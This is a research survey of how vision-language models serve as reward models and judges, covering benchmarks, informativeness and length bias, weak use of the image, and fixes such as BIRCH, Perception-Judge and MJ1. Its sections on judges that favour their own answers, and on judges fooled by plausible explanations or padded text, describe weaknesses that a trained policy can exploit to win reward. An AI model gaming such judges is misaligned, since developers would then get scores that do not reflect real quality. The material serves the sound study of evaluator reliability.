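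Judges also compared a reference answer with a copy that had irrelevant text added. MiniCPM-V 4.5, an open model, preferred the padded copy whichever answer came first in 80 per cent of pairs, while GPT-5.4 did so in only 3 per cent. But GPT-5.4 preferred its own answer to the reference in 94 per cent of pairs. Zhao and colleagues regard this as bias towards its own work. Some of its answers may have been better than the references, however, and the test did not include human verdicts that could settle this.

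### What trained reward models gained

Training on preference pairs can raise scores on VL-RewardBench considerably. In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, kept its vision encoder fixed and used the Bradley-Terry loss to train the rest on about 190,000 preference pairs. They compared the result with the original model, which is a general VLM, and with InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward, an earlier reward model of the same size.

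| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.4% | 42.0% | 63.0% | 48.0% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 66.0% | 80.0% | 61.0% | 73.1% |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward | 80.3% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 68.8% |

Accuracy on the hallucination group nearly doubled, while accuracy on reasoning fell slightly. Since the vision encoder did not change, the gain must come from how the model used the visual features or from what it had learned about the text. The training data makes the second explanation plausible for two reasons. It included RLAIF-V, one of the three sources of the hallucination pairs, so the model may have learned patterns that recur in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite preferred answers that an earlier reward model had scored poorly or barely above the rejected ones.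 In those pairs, the model could have learned to identify the preferred answer by GPT-4o's style.

Training on familiar data does not guarantee a high score, though. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a scoring layer trained on RLAIF-V did worse on the hallucination group than one trained on the same number of edited captions. That work trained only a few thousand parameters, while a fully trained reward model could learn many more patterns.

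Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, trained a newer model, Proxy-GRM, that had a higher overall score. It writes criteria for judging a pair of answers, applies them and then gives its verdict. During training, it received an additional reward if a second model could use its criteria to identify the better answer. This reward raised its overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 72.2 to 75.2 per cent. On Multimodal RewardBench, it scored 85.6 per cent, compared with a top score of 72 per cent in that benchmark's original test, but the additional reward accounted for only 0.3 points.

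Comparisons with general VLMs are often out of date. *Learning What Matters* (2026) compares its reward model with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, on VL-RewardBench. A trained 7B model that beats them may not beat a current judge. Results from Hu and colleagues also suggest that gains from training may not carry over to answers from newer models. On pairs of text answers in their reasoning task, the reward model UnifiedReward scored 55.1 per cent, compared with 53.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built on, and 83.8 for GPT-5.

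### When the correct answer is also better written

An item from Multimodal RewardBench illustrates the main limit of preference accuracy. The photograph shows a traffic light, and the question is how many directions a waiting car could take once the light turns green. The preferred answer gives three directions (straight on, left and right) and refers to a sign with arrows between the two red signals. The rejected answer gives two, without explanation. It is wrong about the image, but it is also shorter and less convincing, so someone who had never seen the photograph would probably reject it too.

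Suppose the correct answer is the more convincing one in 80 of 100 pairs. A scorer that always picks the more convincing answer gets 80 pairs right. A scorer that judges only by the image, and reads it correctly four times out of five, also gets 80 right. But in the 20 pairs where the wrong answer is more convincing, the first scorer gets none right and the second gets about 16, so only the second would be safe to use as a reward.

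VL-RewardBench offers some protection against this because its preferred answers are not systematically longer than the rejected ones, and its filter removed pairs on which the small models' shared tendencies led to the right answer. But a reward model can learn other cues from the datasets that supplied the pairs. It could also do well by learning the opposite of the small models' tendencies. A scorer that reversed every Qwen2-VL-7B judgement would get about 81 per cent of the hallucination group right, slightly more than Skywork-VL Reward, although the reversal adds no ability to interpret images.

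## Judges that prefer the more informative answer

In April 2026, Zou and colleagues tested how closely real judges resemble a scorer that picks the more convincing answer without checking the image. They used VL-RewardBench, but most of their test pairs were 7,756 comparisons from an older benchmark, *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024). *MLLM-as-a-Judge* collected 4,414 instructions about images from 14 datasets, which included photographs, charts and maths problems. Six VLMs answered them, and six team members, who were told to ignore length, labelled the answers.

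The 2024 work already suggested that judges could compare answers without the image. On a small sample without ties, GPT-4V agreed with people in 87.8 per cent of comparisons when it had a written description of the image, and in 86.8 per cent when it had no visual information. The description mattered more when GPT-4V scored answers one at a time. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.44 with the description and 0.30 without it.

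### How much the image improves accuracy

Zou and colleagues gave each judge the same pairs with and without the image, and calculated

image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | Score | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without | Score |
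|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 0.99 | 61.1% | 57.9% | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 1.98 | 56.3% | 53.7% | 2.54 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.82 | 59.5% | 55.4% | 4.02 |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 56.2% | 53.3% | 2.89 | 44.8% | 42.6% | 2.13 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | −1.01 | 48.8% | 46.3% | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | −0.13 | 56.0% | 54.1% | 1.88 |

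The image added less than 3 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and less than 5 on VL-RewardBench for every judge. Two judges did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are "nearly blind to images", but the score can't establish this because the verdicts the image corrects and those it spoils cancel out. If the image corrected a judge's verdict in 155 of 1,000 pairs and spoiled it in 145, the score would be only 1 point, even though the image had changed 300 verdicts. Other evidence suggests that judges do get some information from the image. When *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) replaced the image with a blank one, nearly every judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

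Newer judges, from 2025, also differ widely in how much their scores depend on the image. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 VLMs score single answers from 1 to 10, then replaced the image with a black one and measured how far the score fell, as a share of the largest possible fall. A drop from 9 to 5 counts as 0.5. The average was 0.29, so most judges continued to give high scores to answers they could no longer check. But Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.91 and Claude Opus 4.5 0.68, while GPT-5.1 reached only 0.19 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.05.

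### Measuring the preference for detail

To explain the low image reliance scores, Zou and colleagues looked at how informative the answers were. An informative answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. They gave GPT-4o each question and its two answers, without the image, and had it choose the more informative answer. They told it to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and to disregard whether the answers were correct.

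This divides the pairs into two groups. In 68 per cent of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, people had preferred the more informative answer, and in the other 32 per cent they had preferred the less informative one. Zou and colleagues treat the second group as cases where the extra detail is misleading. They define

informativeness bias = accuracy in the first group − accuracy in the second group

A judge that does equally well in both groups has a bias of zero. The table also gives length bias, which is calculated the same way but with the longer answer in place of the more informative one.

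| Judge | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 19.3 |

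GPT-4o chose the more informative answer in 85.3 per cent of pairs when people agreed with that choice, and still chose it in 73.7 per cent when they did not. The benchmark's mix of pairs hides most of this weakness:

0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 ≈ 66 per cent

0.50 × 85.3 + 0.50 × 26.3 ≈ 56 per cent

A rule that always picked the more informative answer would score 68 per cent on the original mix of pairs, about the same as the best of the eight judges tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 67.6 per cent. If the more informative answer were correct in half the pairs, the rule would score 50 per cent and GPT-4o would do only slightly better than guessing.

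A judge can have a low bias and still be inaccurate, since random guessing would have a bias of zero. Phi-4-multimodal had the lowest bias in the table and also the lowest overall accuracy, at 59.2 per cent.

On both benchmarks, the image helped every judge more in the group where people preferred the less informative answer. Removing the image increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. Judges therefore used the image to some extent in the cases where they needed it, but this seldom overcame their preference for detail.

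### Can the labels be trusted?

The measurement relies on GPT-4o's labels for which answer is more informative. Zou and colleagues had people label 100 pairs from each benchmark, and they agreed with GPT-4o on 91 and 94 per cent of the pairs. Random labelling errors would mix the two groups and make the bias look smaller than it is. GPT-4o was also one of the judges, so its labels may match its own preferences unusually well. But Llama 3.2 90B had a bias of 52.9 points on the same labels, so that match cannot be the main explanation for the bias.

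The judges' bias is measured against human preferences, so people have a bias of zero by definition. Yet *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that human preference scores for text give too little weight to factual accuracy and that annotators favour assertive answers. If the annotators here were also drawn to confident detail, some verdicts counted as correct are wrong, and the judges' true bias is larger than measured.

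People may also prefer the shorter answer for reasons other than accuracy. In one MLLM-as-a-Judge pair, the question is what fills a balloon that a boy is holding. The preferred answer says it is a light gas. The longer answer describes the balloon's shape, string and reflective surface but never says what is inside, a fault that a judge could notice without the image.

A single preference label does not show which criterion decided it. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) therefore collected separate human labels for criteria such as completeness, visual detail and absence of hallucination, mostly on answers of similar length. The labels favoured different answers in 206 of 299 open-ended items, but the team had deliberately kept items with such conflicts. The best judge matched the human labels on every criterion in only 33 per cent of open-ended items. Items had 3.3 criteria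 on average, so this corresponds to about 72 per cent accuracy on each criterion if errors are independent.

Common judging instructions add to the ambiguity by listing accuracy alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. A judge that rewards detail is partly following its instructions. Testing the same judges with a prompt that puts accuracy first would show how much of the bias comes from the instructions.

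Zou and colleagues also found mistakes in the human labels and corrected them before running their tests. In one VL-RewardBench pair, people preferred an answer that places an American flag to the right of a red car, then recommends pushing the car to the left to bring the two closer. The other answer gives the same wrong direction but leaves out the contradictory explanation. Zou and colleagues do not report how many labels they changed. If the people correcting the labels already expected judges to favour detail, they may have noticed some kinds of mistake more readily than others.

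Leaving the errors in would have caused a different problem, because random label errors can make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose one label in ten is wrong. People prefer the more informative answer in most pairs, so most wrong labels move a pair from this larger group into the smaller one, where the less informative answer is labelled as preferred. About 23 per cent of the labels in the smaller group would then be wrong, compared with 4 per cent in the larger, so even a perfect judge would have a measured bias of 19 points.

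Such errors could inflate the figures but can hardly explain GPT-4o's score of 26.3 per cent in the smaller group. An unbiased judge that is usually right would score below 50 per cent in that group only if more than half of its labels were wrong.

### Separating detail from length

More informative answers are usually longer, so the judges might simply prefer length. Chen and colleagues found such a preference in 2024 when they used GPT-4 to lengthen answers without changing their intended meaning. The scores GPT-4V gave the answers rose by 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

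To separate informativeness from length, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o extend the shorter answer in each pair by repeating its content or adding words, without adding information. They kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by at most five words. The remaining informativeness bias ranged from 26 to 45.5 points across four judges and both benchmarks. GPT-4o's fell from 59.0 to 44.6 on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7.

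Length therefore explains part of the preference but probably not most of it. However, padding the shorter answer, which is usually the less informative one, also makes it repetitive. A judge might reject it for its poor style, which would make the remaining bias look larger. Shortening the more informative answer instead, while keeping its facts, would test the effect of length without adding repetition.

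### When the judge knows the answer

In the park example the judge could answer the question correctly, and Zou and colleagues describe several similar cases. These cases are evidence against poor vision as the explanation for the results, although a judge that cannot check the details would have little to rely on except how informative each answer is.

In one example, Phi-4-multimodal preferred a description of a cat on a silver laptop, although its own description correctly called the laptop black. In another, Llama 3.2 90B preferred an answer that put a motorcyclist's cigarette in his right hand. Its own response to the same instruction correctly placed the cigarette in his mouth.

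These examples show that the failure can occur even when the judge perceives the image correctly, but Zou and colleagues do not count how often this happens. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also uses direct questions to distinguish perception errors from scoring errors.

### BIRCH: correcting the answers before comparing them

To make judges use what they can see, Zou and colleagues propose a procedure called BIRCH. It requires no training and has three steps:

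1. The judge receives the image, the question and both answers, and corrects each answer. It changes claims that conflict with the image and removes unsupported ones, with a note explaining why. For example, it replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact model cannot be confirmed.
2. It merges the corrected answers into a single reference that keeps the valid details from both.
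3. It compares the original answers with this reference and chooses the better one, with the image still available.

BIRCH combines its first two steps in one request, so it takes one more request than ordinary judging. With LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B, the time per pair rose from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

In a simpler method, the judge writes its own answer to the question and uses that as the reference. The table compares the methods for GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The last column averages the two groups, which gives the accuracy GPT-4o would have on an even mix.

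| Method | Overall accuracy | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer | Informativeness bias | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 55.8% |
| Self-written reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 | 56.3% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 | 67.7% |

BIRCH raised accuracy in both groups, so it did more than make GPT-4o less likely to choose detailed answers. All eight judges improved on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. The gains were generally larger for judges with better vision, which are more likely to correct the answers properly.

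### Why a self-written reference can lower accuracy

A reference answer written without seeing the candidates leaves out many things they mention. Asked for the make of a car, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only that it was a Volkswagen. It then rejected the answer people preferred, which also said the car was electric or hybrid and pointed to its charging cable. The reference did not mention the cable, so the judge treated a reasonable inference as unsupported.

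As the last column of the table shows, the self-written reference hardly improved GPT-4o's ability to distinguish better answers from worse ones. It mainly made GPT-4o less likely to choose the informative answer, which lowers overall accuracy on a benchmark where that answer is usually preferred. Among the eight judges, a self-written reference lowered accuracy for five on MLLM-as-a-Judge but raised it for six on VL-RewardBench.

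Text-only judges behave similarly. In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 revise one of the two candidate answers, using the other as guidance, and use the revision as a reference. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, a self-written reference lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 70.9 to 67.7 per cent, while the revised answer raised it to 72.9. On LLMBar, whose pairs are deliberately misleading, accuracy rose from 72.6 per cent to 79.9 with the self-written reference and 79.0 with the revised answer.

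A caption of the image has the same weakness as a self-written answer. In the park example, the caption did not mention whether a name was visible, so the judge still accepted the invented one. Adding captions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy slightly on both benchmarks.

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) uses a related method in which the judge first describes the visual input, then lists the claims in each answer and checks them against its description. Without training, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B by 3.8 points on comparisons of edited images and by 1.7 points on visual reasoning, with 500 pairs in each test. Because the judge writes the description before it lists the claims, the description may omit details needed to check them. In BIRCH, by contrast, the candidate answers determine which details the judge verifies.

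Just telling a judge to consider everything is less dependable. Lee and colleagues told three judges to inspect the image, the question and the answer separately before giving a score. On a scale from 0 to 1, average reliability across their tests rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only from 0.647 to 0.653 for LLaVA-Critic-7B, which was trained specifically to judge.

### The bias that remains

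BIRCH reduced GPT-4o's informativeness bias by only about a quarter, from 59.0 to 44.8 points. One reason is that GPT-4o also writes the reference and can copy an error from the answers into it. When a chart showed 5,200 million likes for a TikTok user, one answer gave the correct figure and the other gave 5.2 million with an explanation. GPT-4o put 5.2 million into the reference and then chose the wrong answer because it matched the reference. The instructions for the last step describe the reference as reliable, which makes such an error harder to reverse.

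Even a correct reference does not always help. For the balloon question, GPT-4o's reference described the balloon as containing gas, probably helium. GPT-4o still preferred the answer that never mentioned the contents, because that answer was more detailed.

To check the references, Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 score them and the original answers for correctness. The original answers averaged 3.1 and 3.2, compared with 4.4 for references by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7 for those by LLaVA 1.5 13B. But a merged reference contains details from both answers, so GPT-5 may have scored it higher for being more informative. Human checks of individual claims would be better evidence.

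When people preferred the less informative of two answers, GPT-4o chose the more informative one 74 per cent of the time with ordinary judging and 55 per cent with BIRCH. If developers used the BIRCH verdicts as DPO labels, more than half of these pairs would still train the policy towards the answer people rejected.

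## Judges that see correctly and still score the wrong answer higher

Zou and colleagues described judges that answered a question about an image correctly and still chose the wrong answer, but they did not count how often this happens. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) counted these cases in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They define perceptual judgment bias as a judge's failure to score a correct answer higher than one that contradicts the image, so a tie also counts as an error.

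### A direct question for each pair

Park and colleagues took correct answers to questions from MLLM-as-a-Judge and changed only visual details, such as a colour, a count or a position. Each altered answer kept the original's structure, fluent wording and reasoning. The judge compared the two answers and, in a separate test, answered a direct question about the image.

If the judge misranks the pair and also fails the direct question, it probably could not see the detail. If it passes the direct question but still misranks the pair, Park and colleagues attribute the error to response anchoring, in which the judge relies on the answer's description of the image even though its own reading is correct.

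| Judge | Correct | Wrong, and failed the direct question | Wrong, but passed the direct question | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Perception-Judge | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

Park and colleagues trained Perception-Judge to reduce the bias. They built it on Flex-Judge, which Ko, Kim and colleagues (*FLEX-Judge*, 2025) made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 1,000 written judgements of text answers. This training data had no images, so it had no examples of an answer that conflicts with an image. Flex-Judge made a third fewer errors of the first kind than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only a seventh fewer anchoring errors.

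The two answers in a pair contain about the same amount of detail, so informativeness bias can hardly explain these errors.

In their conference slides, Park and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a bigger problem than failing to see the image. The figures support this only weakly, because a judge that cannot see a detail will sometimes guess the right answer to the direct question. If it did so one time in five, 3.5 of the 16.4 points attributed to anchoring in Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be failures of perception. Perception failures would then outnumber anchoring errors, at 17.5 per cent against 12.9. For Flex-Judge, the two would be equal. Anchoring would still account for more than 40 per cent of each judge's errors.

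The figures could also understate anchoring. A judge that accepts whatever an answer claims would rate both answers equally and, if it had to choose, would pick the correct one about half the time. Each anchoring error counted would then correspond to about two pairs in which the judge did not use its own reading of the image.

### Correct readings in the judge's own words

Sometimes the judge's explanation contains the correct reading. One image is a table of Nobel Prize winners, and the question is how many more winners Canada had than Italy in the 1990s. The table gives 8 for Canada and 1 for Italy, but the answer being scored gives 7 and 3, a difference of 4. People scored this answer 1 out of 5. Flex-Judge stated both of the table's figures correctly and wrote that the difference is 7, but then it quoted the answer's figures, called them accurate and scored the answer 5.

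In another example, the question is how many miles per gallon an average city bus gets, and the image is a street scene. The answer says that the image does not provide this information, and people gave it 4 out of 5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Flex-Judge also found that the figure was not in the image, but both gave the answer only 2, partly because it did not contain a number. This differs from anchoring because the answer is right about the image. Used as a reward, however, the score would encourage guessing, as would the verdict on the park's name.

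The answer being scored can also influence what the judge reads from the image. In one example, the answer gave counts of nine green particles in one flask and seven in another. A judge without the new training began its own count, repeatedly referred back to the numbers in the answer, then confirmed them and gave a score of 5. Human raters gave the answer a 1. Asking the judge directly about the image cannot reveal this kind of error, because it might count correctly when no answer suggests a number.

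Lee and colleagues found a related failure when they replaced images with unrelated ones. In one case, the judge wrote that the image was unrelated but that this did not affect the task. It then checked only whether the answer was internally consistent, although the numbers in the answer should have come from the image. According to *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, added explanations also cause errors, even on easy questions that judges answer correctly on their own.

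### Why faulty reasoning is easier to catch

Park and colleagues also wrote answers that combine a visual error with a mistake in reasoning. The untrained judges told these apart from correct answers more than 80 per cent of the time. When the visual error was the only fault, their accuracy was over 10 per cent lower.

In the Nobel table example, a judge can reject "Canada had 8 and Italy had 3, so Italy had more" without looking at the table, because the answer contradicts itself. "Canada had 8 and Italy had 3, so Canada had 5 more" is consistent, and the judge can only tell it is wrong by checking the table, which gives Italy 1.

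### Training on one correct and two altered answers

To train a judge on this distinction, Park and colleagues built a dataset from MMPR, an existing collection of preference pairs. A strong VLM such as GPT-5 did most of the work:

1. It compared the preferred answer in each pair with the known right answer and discarded those that did not match. A preferred answer may only be the less bad of two wrong ones.
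2. It listed three to six visible details that matter for the question and do not appear in the question's wording.
3. It wrote a version of the answer in which some of these details were wrong, and another that also contained a mistake in reasoning. Both kept the format of the original.
4. A filter removed altered answers whose final result was still correct.

This produced about 3,000 examples, each with a correct answer, an answer with a visual error and an answer with both kinds of error. Nearly half are general questions about photographs, and the rest cover science, maths, receipts, charts and image quality. Like POVID's method, this one depends on VLMs being better at inserting a subtle error on request than at detecting one.

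The filter in the last step limits what the judge can learn. In these examples, a wrong visual detail always leads to a wrong final result, so the data contain no answers that reach the right conclusion despite including an invented detail. Such answers are a common form of hallucination in long descriptions.

### Rewarding the right order

Park and colleagues trained the judge with GRPO. The judge scores all three answers, and its reward depends on the order of the scores. It gets no reward if its output is in the wrong format.

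| Judge's order, best to worst | Reward |
|---|---|
| correct, visual error, both errors | 1 |
| correct, both errors, visual error | 2/3 |
| visual error, correct, both errors | 2/3 |
| visual error, both errors, correct | 1/3 |
| both errors, correct, visual error | 1/3 |
| both errors, visual error, correct | 0 |

The paper presents the reward as a form of edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. In practice, it equals the share of the three pairs that the judge puts in the right order. In the third row, for example, the judge gets two of the three pairs right because it ranks the answer with a visual error above the correct answer, but ranks both above the answer with two errors.

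For each example, the judge writes five verdicts, and GRPO compares their rewards. If three verdicts rank the answers correctly and two rank the answer with the visual error first, the average reward is 0.87 and the standard deviation is 0.16. The three correct verdicts then get an advantage of about +0.8 and the other two about −1.2, so training makes the judge less likely to rank the answer with the visual error first.

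The training should stop the judge from ranking the answer with the visual error above the correct one, but the reward penalises that mistake no more than swapping the two wrong answers. A reward that gave more weight to the correct answer's position would address the problem more directly.

### Fewer errors on edited pairs

After training, the judge made errors on 14.3 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 23.5 per cent for Flex-Judge. Anchoring errors, which the training was designed to reduce, fell by 46 per cent, while other errors fell by 29 per cent.

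But the improvement was much smaller on unedited answers. On those from MLLM-as-a-Judge, excluding ties, the judges' agreement with people rose only from 62.3 to 64.5 per cent. People's preferences between such answers often depend on things other than visual accuracy, which limits how much this training could help. Perception-Judge may also have learned to recognise edited text, as reward models trained on POVID seem to have done, since the error test uses the same kind of edits as the training data. Running the test without images would help to separate these explanations, because a judge that relies on the image should then fall to about 50 per cent.

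The ablation compares different training data and rewards, with 10,000 training examples in each run. The main measure is the correlation between the judge's scores for single answers and human scores. The published averages for these runs differ from the plain means across the benchmark's 14 datasets, so the table gives both.

| Training data | Reward | Correlation, published average | Correlation, plain mean | Agreement with people on pairs |
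|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Flex-Judge) | none | 0.404 | 0.303 | 62.3% |
| MMPR | pairs | 0.454 | 0.332 | 64.1% |
| New data | pairs | 0.458 | 0.328 | 64.4% |
| New data | ranking | 0.476 | 0.359 | 64.8% |

Most of the increase in the published average came from training on MMPR's ordinary preference pairs. With the same reward, the new data added only 0.004 to that average and did slightly worse than MMPR on the plain mean. The ranking reward added 0.018 to the published average and 0.031 to the plain mean.

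The new data still has a use, because the ranking reward needs three answers in a known order, which ordinary preference pairs do not provide. However, the ablation measures agreement with people, and the breakdown into perception and anchoring errors does not include a judge trained on MMPR. Generic training might also have reduced anchoring, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 23.5 to 14.3 per cent is due to the visual edits.

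The difference in averaging also affects the comparison with proprietary judges. Park and colleagues describe Perception-Judge as comparable to GPT-4o at scoring single answers, with an average of 0.466 after training on 3,000 examples, against 0.439 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's figure is a plain mean, and Perception-Judge's plain mean is 0.350, which is above Flex-Judge's 0.303 but below GPT-4o's.

A companion abstract on judging maths and science answers reports the largest gains on those tasks. In the main paper's scores for single answers, however, Perception-Judge's correlation with human judgments rose more on COCO photographs (from 0.201 to 0.293) than on maths (from 0.468 to 0.487).

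The method also improved other models' agreement with people in pairwise comparisons. Agreement rose from 66.3 to 69.1 per cent for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a newer VLM that reasons before it answers, and from 69.4 to 70.9 per cent for a 32B version of Flex-Judge.

A judge can agree with people and still misread the image. One answer puts 2010 sales of organic biscuits and snack bars at $21.1 billion. Before training, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking read the chart's axis as millions and treated the figure as an error. After training, it read the axis as billions and scored the answer 5, as people had. The figure seems very high for these products, so the model's first reading may have been right.

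Training on edited answers also cannot give a judge visual ability it lacks. In one of the paper's failure cases, the answer describes a man holding a plate at a 90-degree angle, and people gave it 1 out of 5. Perception-Judge judged the description of the plate accurate, as Flex-Judge had.

### MJ1: observations before scores

Kumar and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by making the judge work in a set order. Their judge, MJ1, from March 2026, first describes the images, then checks each answer's claims against that description. It then compares the answers on criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and gives each a different score from 1 to 10. They put the description first because earlier studies had found that VLMs pay less attention to the image as their output gets longer. An ordinary judge gives its score at the end, when this attention is weakest.

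They built MJ1 on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. The model first learned the procedure from written examples and then trained with GRPO. Of the 70,000 training examples, 20,000 came from RLAIF-V and the others concerned generated or edited images. The reward has three parts:

reward = format (up to 0.2) + correct preference (0 or 1) + consistency (0 or 1)

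For the consistency part, the training program swaps the two answers and the matching labels in the judge's notes. It deletes the final comparison and scores, and the judge writes them again. The judge earns the point if it still prefers the same answer in its new position. Without this reward, the model chose the first answer about twice as often as the second during training, although each was correct equally often. The reward almost eliminated this imbalance.

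The table shows accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

| Task | Base model | MJ1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated from text | 60.0% | 80.2% | 74.4% |
| Edited images | 59.5% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
| Mixtures of text and images | 57.3% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Visual reasoning | 57.3% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| Average | 58.5% | 77.0% | 76.3% |

MJ1 had a slightly higher average than Gemini 3 Pro but did worse on visual reasoning, the only task that concerns answers about images. Even there, Li and colleagues report that only 350 of about 1,000 pairs have text-only answers.

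MJ1 still gained 19 points over its base model on visual reasoning. In the earlier test without training, the prescribed order of steps added only 1.7 points on this task, so most of the gain probably came from training. Kumar and colleagues report no training run without the consistency reward, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from that reward.

### Consistent verdicts can still be ungrounded

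Swapping the answers reveals whether a judge favours a position, but not whether it is anchored, because a judge that accepts the more plausible answer will accept it in either position. Suppose MJ1 described the park photograph as showing a name inscribed on the bench. The swap keeps this description, so MJ1 would prefer the invented name both times and earn the consistency point. It would lose only the reward for the correct preference.

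Even that reward does not correct the judge's most persistent errors, because Kumar and colleagues skip every training example on which all of the judge's original attempts choose the wrong answer. They do this to prevent the judge from collecting reward for format alone.

Kumar and colleagues themselves warn of "consistency theater", in which a judge produces observations, checks and verdicts that fit together but do not depend on the image. They think this is hard for a judge to do, because it must write its observations before reaching a verdict, but they do not rule it out. They also note that unless the training data include pairs that the judge cannot decide from text alone, the consistency reward does not encourage it to use the image.

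The test offered as evidence that consistency reflects use of the image gave the untrained base model the real images, a blank grey square or images from other examples. Its verdicts were most consistent when it had the real images and least consistent when it had images from other examples. Its accuracy fell close to chance with either substitute. However, some of the pairs came from the image-editing task, where the judge compares the images themselves, so removing them was bound to matter. The test was also run before the consistency training, and a model rewarded for consistency may find new ways to be consistent.

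A more direct test would keep the answer fixed, edit the image so that the false claim becomes true, and check whether the verdict changes. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tested nine judges this way, but not Perception-Judge or MJ1.

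## How an added explanation changes a judge's verdict

The explanation that comes with an answer, like a judge's own notes, can be coherent without depending on the image. VLMs often explain their answers, so judges regularly read an argument for an answer before they assess it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced JUPE, a benchmark that measures how much the explanation affects the verdict. JUPE keeps the image, question and proposed answer fixed and varies only the explanation, so a judge that assessed only the answer would always give the same verdict. The tests for informativeness bias and response anchoring instead used answers that made different claims.

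### One answer, six conditions

Cai and colleagues took questions from six existing datasets of medical images, charts and pictures likely to make models hallucinate. They dropped every question that GPT-5.4 got wrong with extended reasoning or flagged as faulty, and drew 250 from the rest. GPT-5.4 mini answered the 180 questions in the main set, getting 96 wrong and 84 right. For the other 70, which are easy, it wrote a wrong answer on purpose.

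| Condition | What accompanies the answer |
|---|---|
| None | nothing |
| Plain justification | reasons for the answer, written afterwards |
| Chain of thought | the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini wrote together with the answer |
| Persuasive | the same reasoning, rewritten to be more convincing |
| Filler | general remarks that would fit any question |
| Mismatched | the reasoning for another question of the same kind |

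One plain justification, for a chart of GDP per person, is that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's ends just above it, so Ethiopia is second lowest. The filler text refers to "key visual elements" and "contextual clues" without identifying them.

Eight open and six proprietary VLMs served as judges. They received the image but no reference answer, and rated whether the final answer was correct on a four-step scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Cai and colleagues counted the lower two steps as rejection and set the proprietary judges' reasoning to the lowest level available. GPT-5.4 had answered all these questions correctly with extended reasoning, but as configured for judging it answered only 58.9 per cent of the main set correctly. Judges that reason at length might therefore do better than these results suggest.

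### Fewer rejections of wrong and correct answers

The table shows the average rejection rates on the main set.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Cai and colleagues use the term "plausibility capture" for judges' tendency to reject fewer wrong answers when an explanation is added. On average, explanations written to persuade were no more effective than plain justifications. Adding a plausible explanation also led judges to accept 36 to 39 per cent of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one, compared with 10 per cent when filler was added.

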